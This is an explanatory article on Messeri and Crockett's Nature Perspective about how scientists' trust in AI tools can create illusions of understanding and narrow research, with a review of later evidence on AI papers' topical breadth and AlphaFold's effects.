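# Messeri and Crockett on AI and Illusions of Understanding in Science

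## The article and its four visions of AI in research

In March 2024 the journal *Nature* published *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a ten-page article by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett. They argue that researchers who trust AI tools as partners can come to believe that they understand more than they do, and that if science is built around such tools, scientists could produce more while understanding less. The article is a Perspective, a format for argument and synthesis, and reports no new experiment. Messeri and Crockett sort scientists' hopes for AI into four "visions" of what it might do in research, then draw on psychology, philosophy and the social study of science to work out what could go wrong if scientists act on these visions.

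Messeri teaches sociocultural anthropology at Yale and studies how communities of experts build new fields. Crockett is a professor of psychology at Princeton with a post in the university's Center for Human Values, according to Ross's *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* (2026). Both are familiar with AI tools. In a joint interview with Scientific American, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett described using machine learning in research for several years and feeling a persistent unease about it.

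### How the article arose

The article grew out of a smaller dispute over whether software can predict from a paper's text if its finding will replicate, meaning that other researchers get the same result when they repeat the study. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, thought it could. They trained a model on the text of 388 papers whose findings other teams had already tried to replicate. They then used it to score 14,126 more papers, which came from the top journals in six subfields of psychology, according to Medical Xpress' *New AI tool identifies factors that predict the reproducibility of psychology research* (2023). The Institute for Policy Research's *An existential crisis for science* reports that the model predicted replication outcomes correctly 65–78% of the time. How good that is depends on the mix of papers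 in the test. If 60% of them had failed to replicate, a program that always answered "no" would be right 60% of the time. Uzzi made a modest case for the tool, suggesting that an author could run a draft through it and treat a bad score as a hint to retrace the steps.

Messeri and Crockett, with the psychologist Xuechunzi Bai and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, objected in a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). Kapoor and Narayanan gave the objections at more length in a post on their blog AI Snake Oil, *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. They argued that the training sample was tiny and that its papers came from different journals and subfields than most of the 14,000. They added that authors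 could game the score by changing their style, after which it would stop measuring anything useful. In a second letter, *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023), Mottelson and Kontogiorgos reported duplicate entries in the training data and found that the predictions tracked language style, which has no causal bearing on whether a finding replicates. Wu and colleagues had tested whether a model trained on one subfield worked on another. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that every paper in the training set had already seemed important enough for someone to try to replicate, so the test could not show how the model would do on ordinary papers. That objection seems right, and more computing power would help less with it than with the others.

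The letter answered a 2023 PNAS paper, although Ars Technica's *Producing more but understanding less* dates the study to 2019. The reference list in *Nature* includes two PNAS papers by the same team, from 2020 and 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing in 2023, place the disputed study "earlier this year" and call the 2020 paper its forerunner. The team's response, also from 2023, is titled *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos*. The 2019 date may come from the papers that the model scored, which dated from 2000 to 2019.

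A second kind of proposal led Messeri and Crockett to turn a letter into an article. Messeri told Scientific American that they decided they had to write something when they saw claims that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could stand in for human subjects. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had asked in the title of a paper whether language models could replace human participants, and recommended them as subjects who "can rapidly answer hundreds of questions without fatigue". *Nature* received Messeri and Crockett's manuscript on 31 July of that year.

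### What the authors read

Messeri and Crockett derived their four visions from recent publications about AI's potential to improve research. They included papers that used the phrase "artificial intelligence" or named an AI method, most often machine learning, natural language processing or large language models. They don't say how many they included. HealthExec's *3 'illusions,' 3 'visions' that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid* reports that they read "100 or so" papers, manuscripts, conference proceedings and books. *AI talk*, a 3M Health Information Systems company blog, describes more than 100 peer-reviewed papers from the previous five years. HealthExec's description fits better, because Messeri and Crockett's reference list also contains preprints and books.

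Reading the literature in this way can show that certain hopes are in print, often in prominent journals, and exactly what their authors promise, but not how many scientists share them. Messeri and Crockett did not survey scientists for the article, and people who publish on AI's potential are likely to be keener on it than their colleagues. Messeri and Crockett also say that their list is not exhaustive and that they kept to the visions most relevant to the risks they wanted to discuss, so it would be circular to cite the four visions as evidence that scientists' plans for AI are mostly risky. They say they capitalise the names as a reminder that people made these visions and that none of them is inevitable.

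The four visions draw on both predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI learns patterns from examples and uses them to classify or forecast new cases. The replication model is predictive, as is a network that sorts images. Generative AI learns how the examples are distributed and produces new ones like them. Language models such as GPT-4, which was current when the article went to press, generate text this way. The visions are defined by the job scientists want AI to do, so a single vision can include both kinds.

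### Oracle, Surrogate, Quant and Arbiter

The Oracle is AI used in designing a study. Researchers have too much to read, much of it is poor, and they have their own biases. To help with this, an Oracle would search, evaluate and summarise the literature and propose hypotheses. One of the article's examples is a 2022 comparison of AI methods for literature reviews, in which Müller and colleagues credit the tools with "increased precision and exhaustiveness". Messeri and Crockett also count AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an Oracle, though it fits less well because it learned from protein sequences and structures and does not read papers.

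Collecting data can be expensive, slow or difficult, and the Surrogate would get round this by generating data in place of measurements or participants. The article cites Argyle and colleagues, who used language models in 2023 to simulate samples of people. In a similar experiment, described in Scientific American, computer scientists put ChatGPT through Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which participants believe they are giving a stranger electric shocks; 75% of the simulated participants went to 300 volts or beyond. Physical scientists also use Surrogates, for instance to simulate how structure forms in the cosmos. Psychologists can't check their Surrogates as astronomers can, against a full simulation from the equations of physics, because they have no such equations for people.

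Quants take over the analysis when data sets are too large or complex for people to curate and interpret. For example, in a 2022 paper that the article cites, Bileschi and colleagues used deep learning to annotate proteins with their functions. Some enthusiasts expect Quants not only to save labour but also to find features of nature that predict well and that no human mind could grasp.

The last vision, the Arbiter, concerns peer review, where reviewers face a flood of papers and grant proposals and may favour well-known names. The Arbiter would judge merit, or the chance that a finding replicates, quickly and without favouritism. The disputed PNAS model is one example. Another is the work of Altmejd and colleagues (2019), who write in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* that they "aim to predict replicability, not understand its causes." Messeri and Crockett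 acknowledge that researchers in this area warn against replacing human experts at present, but they read the vision as one of a future in which that warning no longer applies.

A hypothetical study shows how the four visions connect. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether an apology loses its force the longer it is delayed. She uses an Oracle to review the literature, and it produces a two-page summary and a hypothesis that delay matters more between friends than between strangers. Testing this on real pairs of friends would take a year, so she uses a language model as a Surrogate to simulate 20,000 people who receive apologies after an hour, a week or a decade and each write a paragraph about how they feel. She cannot read that many paragraphs, so she uses a Quant to score them for forgiveness and fit a model that predicts the scores well. After ten days she writes up the project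 as three papers, without having studied any real apologies. Her colleagues have been just as quick, so the journal's editor, who has four times the usual submissions, uses an Arbiter to screen them. The papers that pass add to the literature, so the next psychologist needs an Oracle even more.

Messeri and Crockett write that adopting one vision requires or encourages adopting the next. "Encourages" is the safer word, because the psychologist could have analyzed 20,000 answers with ordinary statistics if she had asked her simulated people for a rating from one to seven. The pressure in publishing looks harder to escape, because somebody has to read or screen whatever faster research produces.

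### The argument in six steps

Messeri and Crockett are concerned with an *epistemic risk*, one that arises from holding incorrect beliefs. Critics of AI in science had already pointed to several such risks, including invented facts, results that fail to reproduce and models that nobody can interpret. Messeri and Crockett focus instead on mistaken beliefs about one's own understanding, which they call illusions of understanding.

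1. AI tools promise to overcome human limits: scarce time and attention on the one hand, bias and subjectivity on the other.
2. That promise invites scientists to trust the tools as partners in producing knowledge.
3. Trust of this kind breeds illusions of understanding.
4. Tools that scientists adopt widely narrow science, towards the questions that suit them and the standpoints built into them.
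5. The illusions hide the narrowing from the scientists themselves.
6. Better technology alone will not cure this, because the trouble lies in how people trust, choose questions and interpret results.

Messeri and Crockett's reading of publications supports only the first step of their argument. They rely on psychological experiments for the claims about trust and illusion, and the claim about narrowing is largely a forecast. A step can also hold without the one before it. Science could narrow even if every researcher judged their own understanding accurately, because AI-assisted work is faster and so multiplies. A scientist could also overrate her grasp of a model in a field as varied as ever. The article is distinctive in combining the two problems, arguing that scientists fail to notice a loss of variety because they feel so well informed. Evidence that researchers do notice the loss and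 correct for it would answer the most original part of the argument, even if the narrowing were real.

The article describes four visions of AI and three illusions, which do not match one to one, and summaries often get the numbers wrong. HealthExec, for example, mentions three visions in its headline and then includes the Surrogate under the Quant in its text. The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands how something works more deeply than one does. The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that scientists are testing every testable hypothesis when they are testing only those that suit AI. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that AI tools have no standpoint or can represent all standpoints. This last illusion alone applies to three visions, because people want Oracles and Arbiters to have no standpoint and Surrogates to have everyone's. Messeri and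 Crockett have since added another illusion. Messeri has announced a joint follow-up article on Surrogates and "illusions of generalizability", and Ross reports that Crockett used the term in a 2026 lecture for the belief that a narrow slice of behaviour, such as a computerised game about sharing ten dollars, can represent behaviour as a whole.

*Nature* published an editorial alongside the article, "Why scientists trust AI too much – and what to do about it". In it, *Nature* discussed the three illusions and urged researchers to see the use of AI "not as inevitable for any particular task, nor as a panacea", but as a choice whose risks and benefits they must weigh. The editorial is a prominent endorsement of the article but adds no evidence.

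### How far the claim reaches

Messeri and Crockett "do not take the position that AI should never be used in scientific research". They say that some approaches, though not necessarily all, may create the risks they describe. They add that the risk may be low for routine tasks, such as composing emails, and for tasks within a researcher's own expertise, such as writing code the researcher could have written unaided given enough time. In the second case, the researcher can tell when the output is wrong. Crockett told Ars Technica that AI is "genuinely useful in my research" and that they expected to keep using it. In Cummings's *Doing more but learning less* (2024), a Yale press release, Messeri says the two are asking for a conversation about how scientists will use the tools.

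Messeri and Crockett can sound more alarmed than this. When Scientific American asked whether it would be an overstatement to call AI, in the worst case, an existential threat to human scientific knowledge production, Crockett said it would not. This is compatible with calling some uses low-risk, because those uses are low-risk for the individual researcher. Messeri and Crockett add that science as a whole is still at risk even when users are competent. A thousand researchers could each use a tool sensibly, on problems they know well, and still all shift towards the problems it handles best.

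## Why scientists trust AI, and the illusion of explanatory depth

People depend on one another for most of what they know. A biologist testing an antibiotic relies on a chemist for the drug's structure and on a statistician for the design of the trial. Psychologists call such a group a community of knowledge, whose members benefit from one another's expertise. Messeri and Crockett point out that members have to keep track of who knows what and decide whom to believe. They call relying on a person or tool for accurate information *epistemic trust*, and they think scientists have several reasons to trust AI in this way.

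Scientists trust AI partly because of the kind of work they do. In experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite, people were more willing to trust AI with tasks that seemed objective, required deliberation, or were ones where human bias would be unwelcome. They also trusted it more when they had a lot to do or the task got harder. Much research fits that description. The way people talk about AI also encourages trust. Researchers have called AI systems "partners for scientists" and hoped they would be more objective than humans. Phrases such as "deep learning" also suggest deep understanding, and people tend to trust whoever seems to understand something more deeply.

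Messeri and Crockett also think that AI tools benefit from people's preference for explanations that are simple, broad, quantitative and reductive (accounting for something in terms of its smaller parts). An Oracle offers a simple summary of a whole literature, a Surrogate offers simulated responses from all kinds of people, a Quant offers a numerical model, and an Arbiter offers a single score for a paper. These can make people feel they understand something, whether or not they do. This part of the argument is less well supported than the rest, because the experiments were about explanations, and a score for a paper's quality doesn't explain anything. The evidence on trust is also limited. It includes studies of consumers, service workers and laypeople, and Messeri and Crockett themselves ask whether such findings will go out of date.

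### Measuring the illusion

People can rely on what others know without harming their own understanding, but they fall into the illusion when they count that knowledge as their own. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, gives a useful test of the difference by treating understanding as an ability. A person who understands something can work out what would happen if things were different. The feeling of having understood is separate. People use it to judge when they can stop looking for more information, and it can come too early.

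In 2002, Rozenblit and the Yale psychologist Frank Keil measured the gap between how well people feel they understand something and how well they can explain it. They first taught volunteers to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale. Wilson writes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that the training used explanations of a crossbow to show what counted as a 1, a 4 and a 7. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, the volunteers then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. After that they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

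In *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview with Cook, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman says that people first rated their understanding around the middle of the scale, on average. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain, and Ylikoski reports that many were shocked by their own ignorance. Ratings for facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta fell little or not at all. This is evidence against general overconfidence as the cause, because overconfidence should have inflated those ratings too.

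The drop could still be a statistical artefact. Wilson discusses one candidate, regression to the mean, in which a rating that is extreme by chance tends to be closer to average the next time. But regression would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, and it would affect ratings of film plots as much as those of zippers. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) raises a stronger objection. In three studies, people who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, then claimed to know less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. So the drop can't come only from finding a specific gap in one's knowledge. Some of it may be a general loss of confidence, in which case its size is a poor measure of how wrong the first rating was.

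People may also be answering an easier question than the one the experimenter asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* raises the possibility that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Somebody who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it. A scientist who can easily run a complicated model could similarly mistake that skill for an understanding of the model, or of whatever it models.

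The experiments closest to Messeri and Crockett's concern involved no explaining. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) briefly described made-up phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain, and told people either that scientists understood the phenomenon or that they did not. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) reports that in the first experiment, with 69 participants, self-rated understanding averaged 2.42 out of 7 when people were told scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when told they didn't. In the last experiment, with 257 participants and a reminder that a description is not an explanation, the averages were 2.10 and 1.90. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan found the same pattern in China in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*.

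These are small differences between low numbers. People knew that they didn't understand helium rain, but they felt slightly less ignorant when somebody else understood it. In another experiment, with 106 participants, some read that scientists had an explanation but that it was a government secret. Ratings averaged 1.93 when scientists could share their explanation, 1.77 when they couldn't and 1.63 when they had no explanation. Sloman and Rabb conclude that the effect occurs only when people have access to the explanation. The averages support that conclusion less firmly than its wording suggests, because 1.77 is about halfway between the other two. If the conclusion is right, it matters here because a chatbot is an expert that a scientist can consult at any hour.

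Searching the internet has a similar effect. Messeri and Crockett cite Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), who reported that people who search for explanations online mistake access to information for knowledge of their own. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated and extended this work in four experiments. People who searched rated their ability to explain higher than did people who read the same explanations without searching, so the extra confidence can't have come from better explanations.

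A language model gives people an explanation without their having to search for it. This could make the effect weaker or stronger, and there is little direct evidence yet. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared chatbot designs using 85 participants and two learning tasks. People who used a standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. A design based on "future-self explanations" brought perceived and actual understanding closest together but required more mental effort. A design that gave guided hints produced the most learning.

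Messeri and Crockett would predict this pattern, though it appeared in people learning set material, not in researchers at work. Cruz (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, cites other studies in which people who relied on language models engaged less and learned less, but calls the literature "very new and preliminary". An illusion of understanding also requires that people fail to notice they have learned less.

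### Predicting without explaining

A model's high predictive accuracy can give a scientist an illusion of explanatory depth. Messeri and Crockett give the example of a researcher who asks a Quant to predict a phenomenon, sees an accuracy of 97% and believes that she understands the phenomenon. They call it the prediction–explanation fallacy when someone uses a model built to predict as though it explained.

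Suppose the researcher wants to know why some orchards lose their fruit in spring. She has aerial photographs of 1,000 orchards, 200 of which lost their crop, and trains a model to pick those out. Frost caused the losses. It settles in hollows, where growers tend to install large fans that mix in warmer air from above. The photographs don't show temperature, but they do show the fans, and the model has learned to detect them. It finds fans in 185 of the 200 orchards that lost their crop and in 15 of the other 800, so it classifies 970 of the 1,000 correctly.

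An insurer could use this model profitably. A grower who took it for an explanation would remove the fans and might lose more fruit, because the fans were helping. The model fails Ylikoski's test because it wrongly predicts what would happen if things were different. If the government paid for fans in every orchard and the same 200 crops failed, the model would predict 1,000 losses, and its accuracy would drop from 97% to 20%. A rival model based on a rough map of night temperatures might be only 90% accurate but correctly identify the cause.

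The fans are easy to spot because they are a single clue with a name. A neural network may rely on thousands of features that have no names, which leaves the researcher with little besides the accuracy figure to judge it by. Messeri and Crockett add that the risk grows when scientists use AI outside their own field, because they are less able to tell when a result is too good to be true. There is also evidence that people trust AI more when they work outside their field.

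Scientists confused prediction with explanation long before machine learning. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) retell an 1886 example from Simon Newcomb. Quinine consumption rises with fever, but only because people in feverish regions take quinine. Isaac Newton made a subtler version of this mistake. When asked in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was most probable, he calculated the right answer but gave a verbal explanation that would have produced wrong answers to slightly different problems.

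### Are scientists any different?

The Newton example is a single anecdote, and the volunteers who rated zippers and glowing rocks were mostly laypeople. Ylikoski suggests several reasons to expect the illusion in scientists too, all offered as hypotheses. Scientists have the same minds as everyone else. Their journals have guidelines for presenting data and methods but not explanations. And when they work on an open question, unlike Keil's volunteers, they have no expert's answer to compare with their own. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, mentions recent views that scientists "may not be so different" from laypeople, and adds that science somehow still works.

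Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, come closer to testing the point. They found that expertise made people more confident that they could explain things, but that this confidence was unwarranted. Once people had written full explanations, they were surprised by the limits of their understanding. More educated people judged themselves accurately in some areas but overrated their grasp of topics related to what they had studied most. Studying a subject is different from doing research in it, so this doesn't settle whether expertise protects scientists, which Messeri and Crockett list as an open question.

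The finding casts some doubt on Messeri and Crockett's suggestion that AI is low-risk for tasks within a researcher's own expertise. Their example of writing code still holds, because coding is a procedure and people judge their knowledge of procedures fairly well. But asking an AI tool to explain a result in one's own field may be riskier than they suggest.

Another doubt is whether scientists trust AI in the first place. Wilkins reports in Futurism that the academic publisher Wiley found that researchers trusted AI less in 2025 than in 2024. In November 2026 the research institute Ai2, which builds AI tools for scientists, released interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists under the title *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Several described checking AI answers against the original papers. They worried about confident answers with subtle errors, and about tools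 that retrieve only the studies that favour a pet hypothesis, a bias that enthusiasts expect Oracles to remove. Besides accuracy, they wanted privacy and to know how an answer was produced and who is accountable for it.

These scientists have not embraced AI as a superhuman colleague. But there were only seventeen of them, Ai2 found them through a network from its earlier surveys, and what they say about checking may differ from what they do when a deadline is close. Trust may also depend on how a tool presents its work. *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of an AI agent in a scientific setting, found that people were willing to rely on the agent as long as it gave references, showed its steps and let them intervene, which is sensible if they open the sources.

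Checking an AI's answers guards against errors, but a researcher can have an illusion of understanding even when the answers are correct. In Sloman and Rabb's experiments, the imaginary scientists really did understand the phenomena. A researcher who confirms every citation in an AI summary has made sure that the summary is accurate, and may feel even more entitled to think that she understands the field. One of Ai2's interviewees questioned whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing.

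### An old problem, and what AI adds

Messeri and Crockett concede that the illusions described so far are "not unique to the AI context". Shiffrin and colleagues, including Keil from the 2002 experiments, find them throughout science. They list nine overlapping forms, including the belief that the best experts fully understand something and an explainer's belief that the listener has understood. They argue from examples and history, without measuring the illusion in a sample of scientists. One example is describing how two measurements vary together, which most scientists would think too basic for them.

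Canadian figures from the 1970s show how that can go wrong. French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97), but fewer in Canada as a whole (1.85 against 1.95). This happened because 85% of the French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where families in both groups were smaller.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) doubts that scientists generally suffer from illusions just because their explanations are incomplete. He argues that scientists who set out to refute theories know that every explanation is provisional. This is a fair objection to calling every gap an illusion, but general modesty may not help much with particulars. A volunteer could admit to being no engineer and still overrate their understanding of a zipper. Heck also recommends formal models for uncovering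 illusions, whereas Shiffrin and colleagues think that precise models tend to magnify them. Both can be right, since scientists discover a gap in their understanding when their model fails but can miss it when the model predicts well.

In a commentary on Messeri and Crockett's paper, Cruz separates illusions that come with doing any research from those that careful thinking can avoid, and argues that language models are adding to the avoidable ones. People raised similar worries about calculators, and Cruz accepts that calculators may have made people worse at mental arithmetic. But the rules of arithmetic are precise and anyone can look them up, Cruz argues, whereas language models take over more complex thinking, can answer the same question differently each time and don't make clear where their answers come from. Tools that link to their sources weaken the criticism about unclear sources.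 Cruz also maintains that language models cannot think, but the worry about users doesn't depend on that claim, because even a flawless assistant could leave its user just as ignorant.

None of this shows that language models cause more illusions of understanding than textbooks, colleagues or search engines do. They could plausibly cause them more often, because they make it so easy to get an explanation without producing one. In the 2002 experiments, trying to explain something lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it.

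Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't forget the world outside the lab*, would rather ask how science can get good results from people who are prone to such errors. They recommend working with other disciplines. A cognitive scientist who studies semi-automated cars may look at drivers' reaction speeds and leave out the road, while an engineer does the reverse. Researchers will find it hard to keep believing that their explanation is complete when a colleague has a very different one. This works only if the colleagues keep asking different questions.

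## Scientific monocultures: narrower questions and fewer standpoints

Messeri and Crockett think AI could create scientific monocultures, which they compare to farming a single crop. Growing one crop saves money because the whole field can be worked in the same way, but it also leaves the whole field vulnerable to the same pests. Similarly, they argue that if AI makes some kinds of research much faster, those kinds will crowd out the rest, and scientists will come to share the same blind spots. They distinguish monocultures of knowing, in which one way of asking and answering questions dominates, from monocultures of knowers, in which one standpoint dominates among the people or tools that produce knowledge.

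A monoculture can do harm even when the tool is good. Messeri and Crockett cite a 2021 mathematical model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which companies that all use the same algorithm make worse decisions overall, even though the algorithm is accurate for each of them. Suppose 20 funders consider an odd but excellent proposal, and each has a 10% chance of seeing its merit. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 88% if they judge independently, but only 10% if they all use the same Arbiter and it is as perceptive as each of them.

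Messeri and Crockett concede that scientists have always rushed to exploit new tools. They expect the rush to AI to be worse because AI is useful in so many fields and because scientists may treat it as a superhuman colleague.

### Questions that suit the tools

Messeri and Crockett cite the move to online studies in social science as a precedent for a monoculture of knowing. Questionnaires are easier to put online than most measures of behaviour, so as online studies spread, self-reports became more common than behavioural measures. A psychologist can ask 1,000 people in an afternoon if they would help a stranger who dropped a bag of oranges, but to find out if they do, she has to stage the accident in person and watch how they respond.

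Sassenberg and Ditrich, whose study Messeri and Crockett cite, found that social psychologists also used larger samples in 2016 than in 2011, which makes flukes less likely. Trading some study of behaviour for larger samples may have been sensible for each researcher, but it could still have led the field as a whole to neglect behaviour.

Messeri and Crockett expect AI to lead scientists to favour questions they can answer with numbers, and to favour prediction over explanation. Numbers are easy to combine and compare across settings, but turning an interview into a score removes most of what was particular to that person. The point about numbers applies less to language models, which can read 500 interviews and summarise them in prose, although the summary may lose as much as a score would.

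Messeri and Crockett's point about hidden choices seems stronger. Someone who builds a tool to estimate political views from social media posts has to make dozens or even hundreds of decisions about what to count and which examples to train on. People who download the tool see only its output. In another study they cite, 73 research teams analysed the same data on immigration and support for social policies and came to different conclusions. If one team had turned its analysis into a popular tool before the others started, there might have been a single answer, which would have looked much more certain.

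Messeri and Crockett think scientists may not notice that they are working in a monoculture, because under the illusion of exploratory breadth they mistake the hypotheses that suit AI for all the hypotheses there are to test. The large number of new findings makes this mistake easier to make.

### Do AI papers cover less ground?

The main test of the narrowing is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model on titles and abstracts to find the papers that used AI, with papers from AI journals and conferences as its examples. The model picked out 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Twelve experts labelled a sample by hand, with three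 experts assigned to each paper. Against their labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

To measure breadth, they used a second model that turns each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found the centre of the group and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times and did the same for papers without AI. The median distance, which they call knowledge extent, was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

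Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after 7.33 years on average, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't. But papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work on a popular result without engaging with each other.

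"Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus" reports in its abstract that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63%. That figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, so it shows only that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. Science as a whole narrows only if scientists write AI papers in place of more varied ones. The career rewards for using AI make this plausible, but the 4.63% doesn't measure it.

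The comparison may also be unfair to AI. Papers that share any one technique, such as X-ray crystallography, would probably lie closer together than papers that don't use it. Because the second model uses titles and abstracts, the words "neural network" could make a paper on skin cancer appear closer to one on asteroids. A single unusual paper can also determine the distance measured for a whole sample, but a second measure, of how evenly papers spread over topics, showed the same pattern.

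It is even harder to establish what causes these patterns. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster in topics with plentiful data, which may both attract scientists and make AI useful. The career figures are also hard to interpret because the analysis counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI scientist, and prolific scientists have more chances to publish one. If AI papers were distributed at random, a scientist with five papers would have about a 4% chance of having written one, and a scientist with 50 about a 31% chance. Prolific scientists probably also come to lead projects sooner. Hao and colleagues still found advantages in papers and citations when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

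One result, however, showed broadening: a paper and all the papers that cite it together covered 3.46% more ground for AI papers than for other papers. AI work seems to start from a narrower set of topics but to be useful to a slightly wider set of people. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, such as systems that classify images, so the study tests the worry about Quants better than the worry about chatbots.

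Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, covered more fields, including the social sciences and humanities. They started from 227 million works and had a language model extract the sentences about a study's methods, then decide whether any of the methods were AI. This helps separate papers that use AI from papers that only discuss it. In most of the 46 fields, the five most common topics made up a share of AI papers about 20 percentage points larger than their share of other papers. Papers that used other methods were no more concentrated than papers that reported no method, so using a method doesn't in itself go with fewer topics. Another method, taken alone, might still be as concentrated as AI. The finding supports Hao and colleagues, but both teams used the same database, OpenAlex.

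Almost 75% of AI papers cite computer science, compared with less than 30% of other papers, and the two groups cite other fields about equally often. This is evidence against AI users losing touch with the rest of science, since one would then expect them to cite other fields less. Castro-Torres and colleagues conclude that AI's potential remains "untapped", because scientists have so far applied it to the few topics where it fits. If they are right, the concentration on those topics should ease as AI spreads, whereas Messeri and Crockett would expect it to last. The comparison pools two decades of papers, so it can't show which expectation is correct.

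### What happened after AlphaFold

AlphaFold's effects are easier to isolate because biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures almost overnight, in July 2021. The predictions added little for proteins whose structure researchers had already worked out by experiment, so Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used those proteins as a comparison group. Their sample covered 570,000 well-documented proteins, only 8% of which had an experimental structure. Basic research on the unsolved proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to the solved ones, so AI had sent basic researchers towards neglected subjects. Hill and Stein found no such shift in early-stage drug research.

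Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, counted the experimental structures that laboratories deposit in a public archive and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For a protein that AlphaFold's confident predictions covered completely, deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and those that laboratories produced tended to be of close relatives of solved proteins. Mohnen and Gans add that a bias towards familiar proteins could reinforce itself, because current experiments supply the training data for future AI.

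Both findings can be true, because a biologist with a good prediction can study what a neglected protein does without anyone determining its structure by experiment. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) is harder to reconcile with them. It uses the same archive and reports that a long decline in the study of novel proteins halted after AlphaFold2, especially among proteins with confident predictions. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because a decline can halt without being followed by a rise.

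These studies make it unlikely that AI always narrows research. Scientists who need large amounts of data to use AI have a reason to crowd into topics where the data already exist. But AlphaFold gave biologists information about proteins they had known almost nothing about, and at least some of them began studying those proteins.

The studies of papers and proteins also do not test the illusion of exploratory breadth, because they record what scientists published, not what they believed. The career figures in Hao and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for any narrowing. A young geologist may know that she is ignoring interesting questions but choose the one with a large data set to improve her chances of getting a job.

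### Who does the asking

In discussing the monoculture of knowers, Messeri and Crockett draw on standpoint theory, which came out of feminist philosophy. It holds that a person's social position can make them better able to know certain things. For example, a wheelchair user knows things about a building that its architect may not. Messeri and Crockett count race, gender, class and disability as part of social position, along with training and career stage.

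For a long time most scientists came from similar backgrounds, and they mistook their shared assumptions for a neutral view. In a 1991 study that Messeri and Crockett cite, the anthropologist Emily Martin showed that biologists had described fertilisation as a romance between an active sperm and a passive egg, which may have delayed a more accurate account. The philosopher Sandra Harding distinguished weak objectivity, in which researchers ignore their own standpoints, from strong objectivity, in which they take those standpoints into account and use their variety as a check, much as journals use several peer reviewers.

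Messeri and Crockett fear that AI will bring back weak objectivity through the illusion of objectivity, since scientists who believe that a tool has no standpoint, or every standpoint, will overlook the one it has. They write in their paper that AI tools embed the standpoints of their training data as well as their developers. Messeri's remark to Scientific American that AI models "represent the views and positions of the people who developed them" is too simple for language models, which also learn from text by millions of people who had no part in building them.

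Standpoint theory has well-known difficulties. If everyone sees from some standpoint, it is hard to say who could judge that one is better than another for a given question. People in the same social position also disagree with each other, and it is unclear how social position bears on a question like the melting point of tin. But Messeri and Crockett's argument needs only the weaker claim that people with different backgrounds tend to make different mistakes and so can catch one another's, which could be true even if no standpoint were better than any other.

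Messeri and Crockett say there is now "abundant empirical evidence" that diversity helps science. Some of this evidence is theoretical, such as Hong and Page's 2004 model, in which a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the most able individuals. The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. In studies of real teams, papers by teams with more ethnic or gender diversity receive more citations, and teams with more varied expertise produce higher-quality, higher-impact patents.

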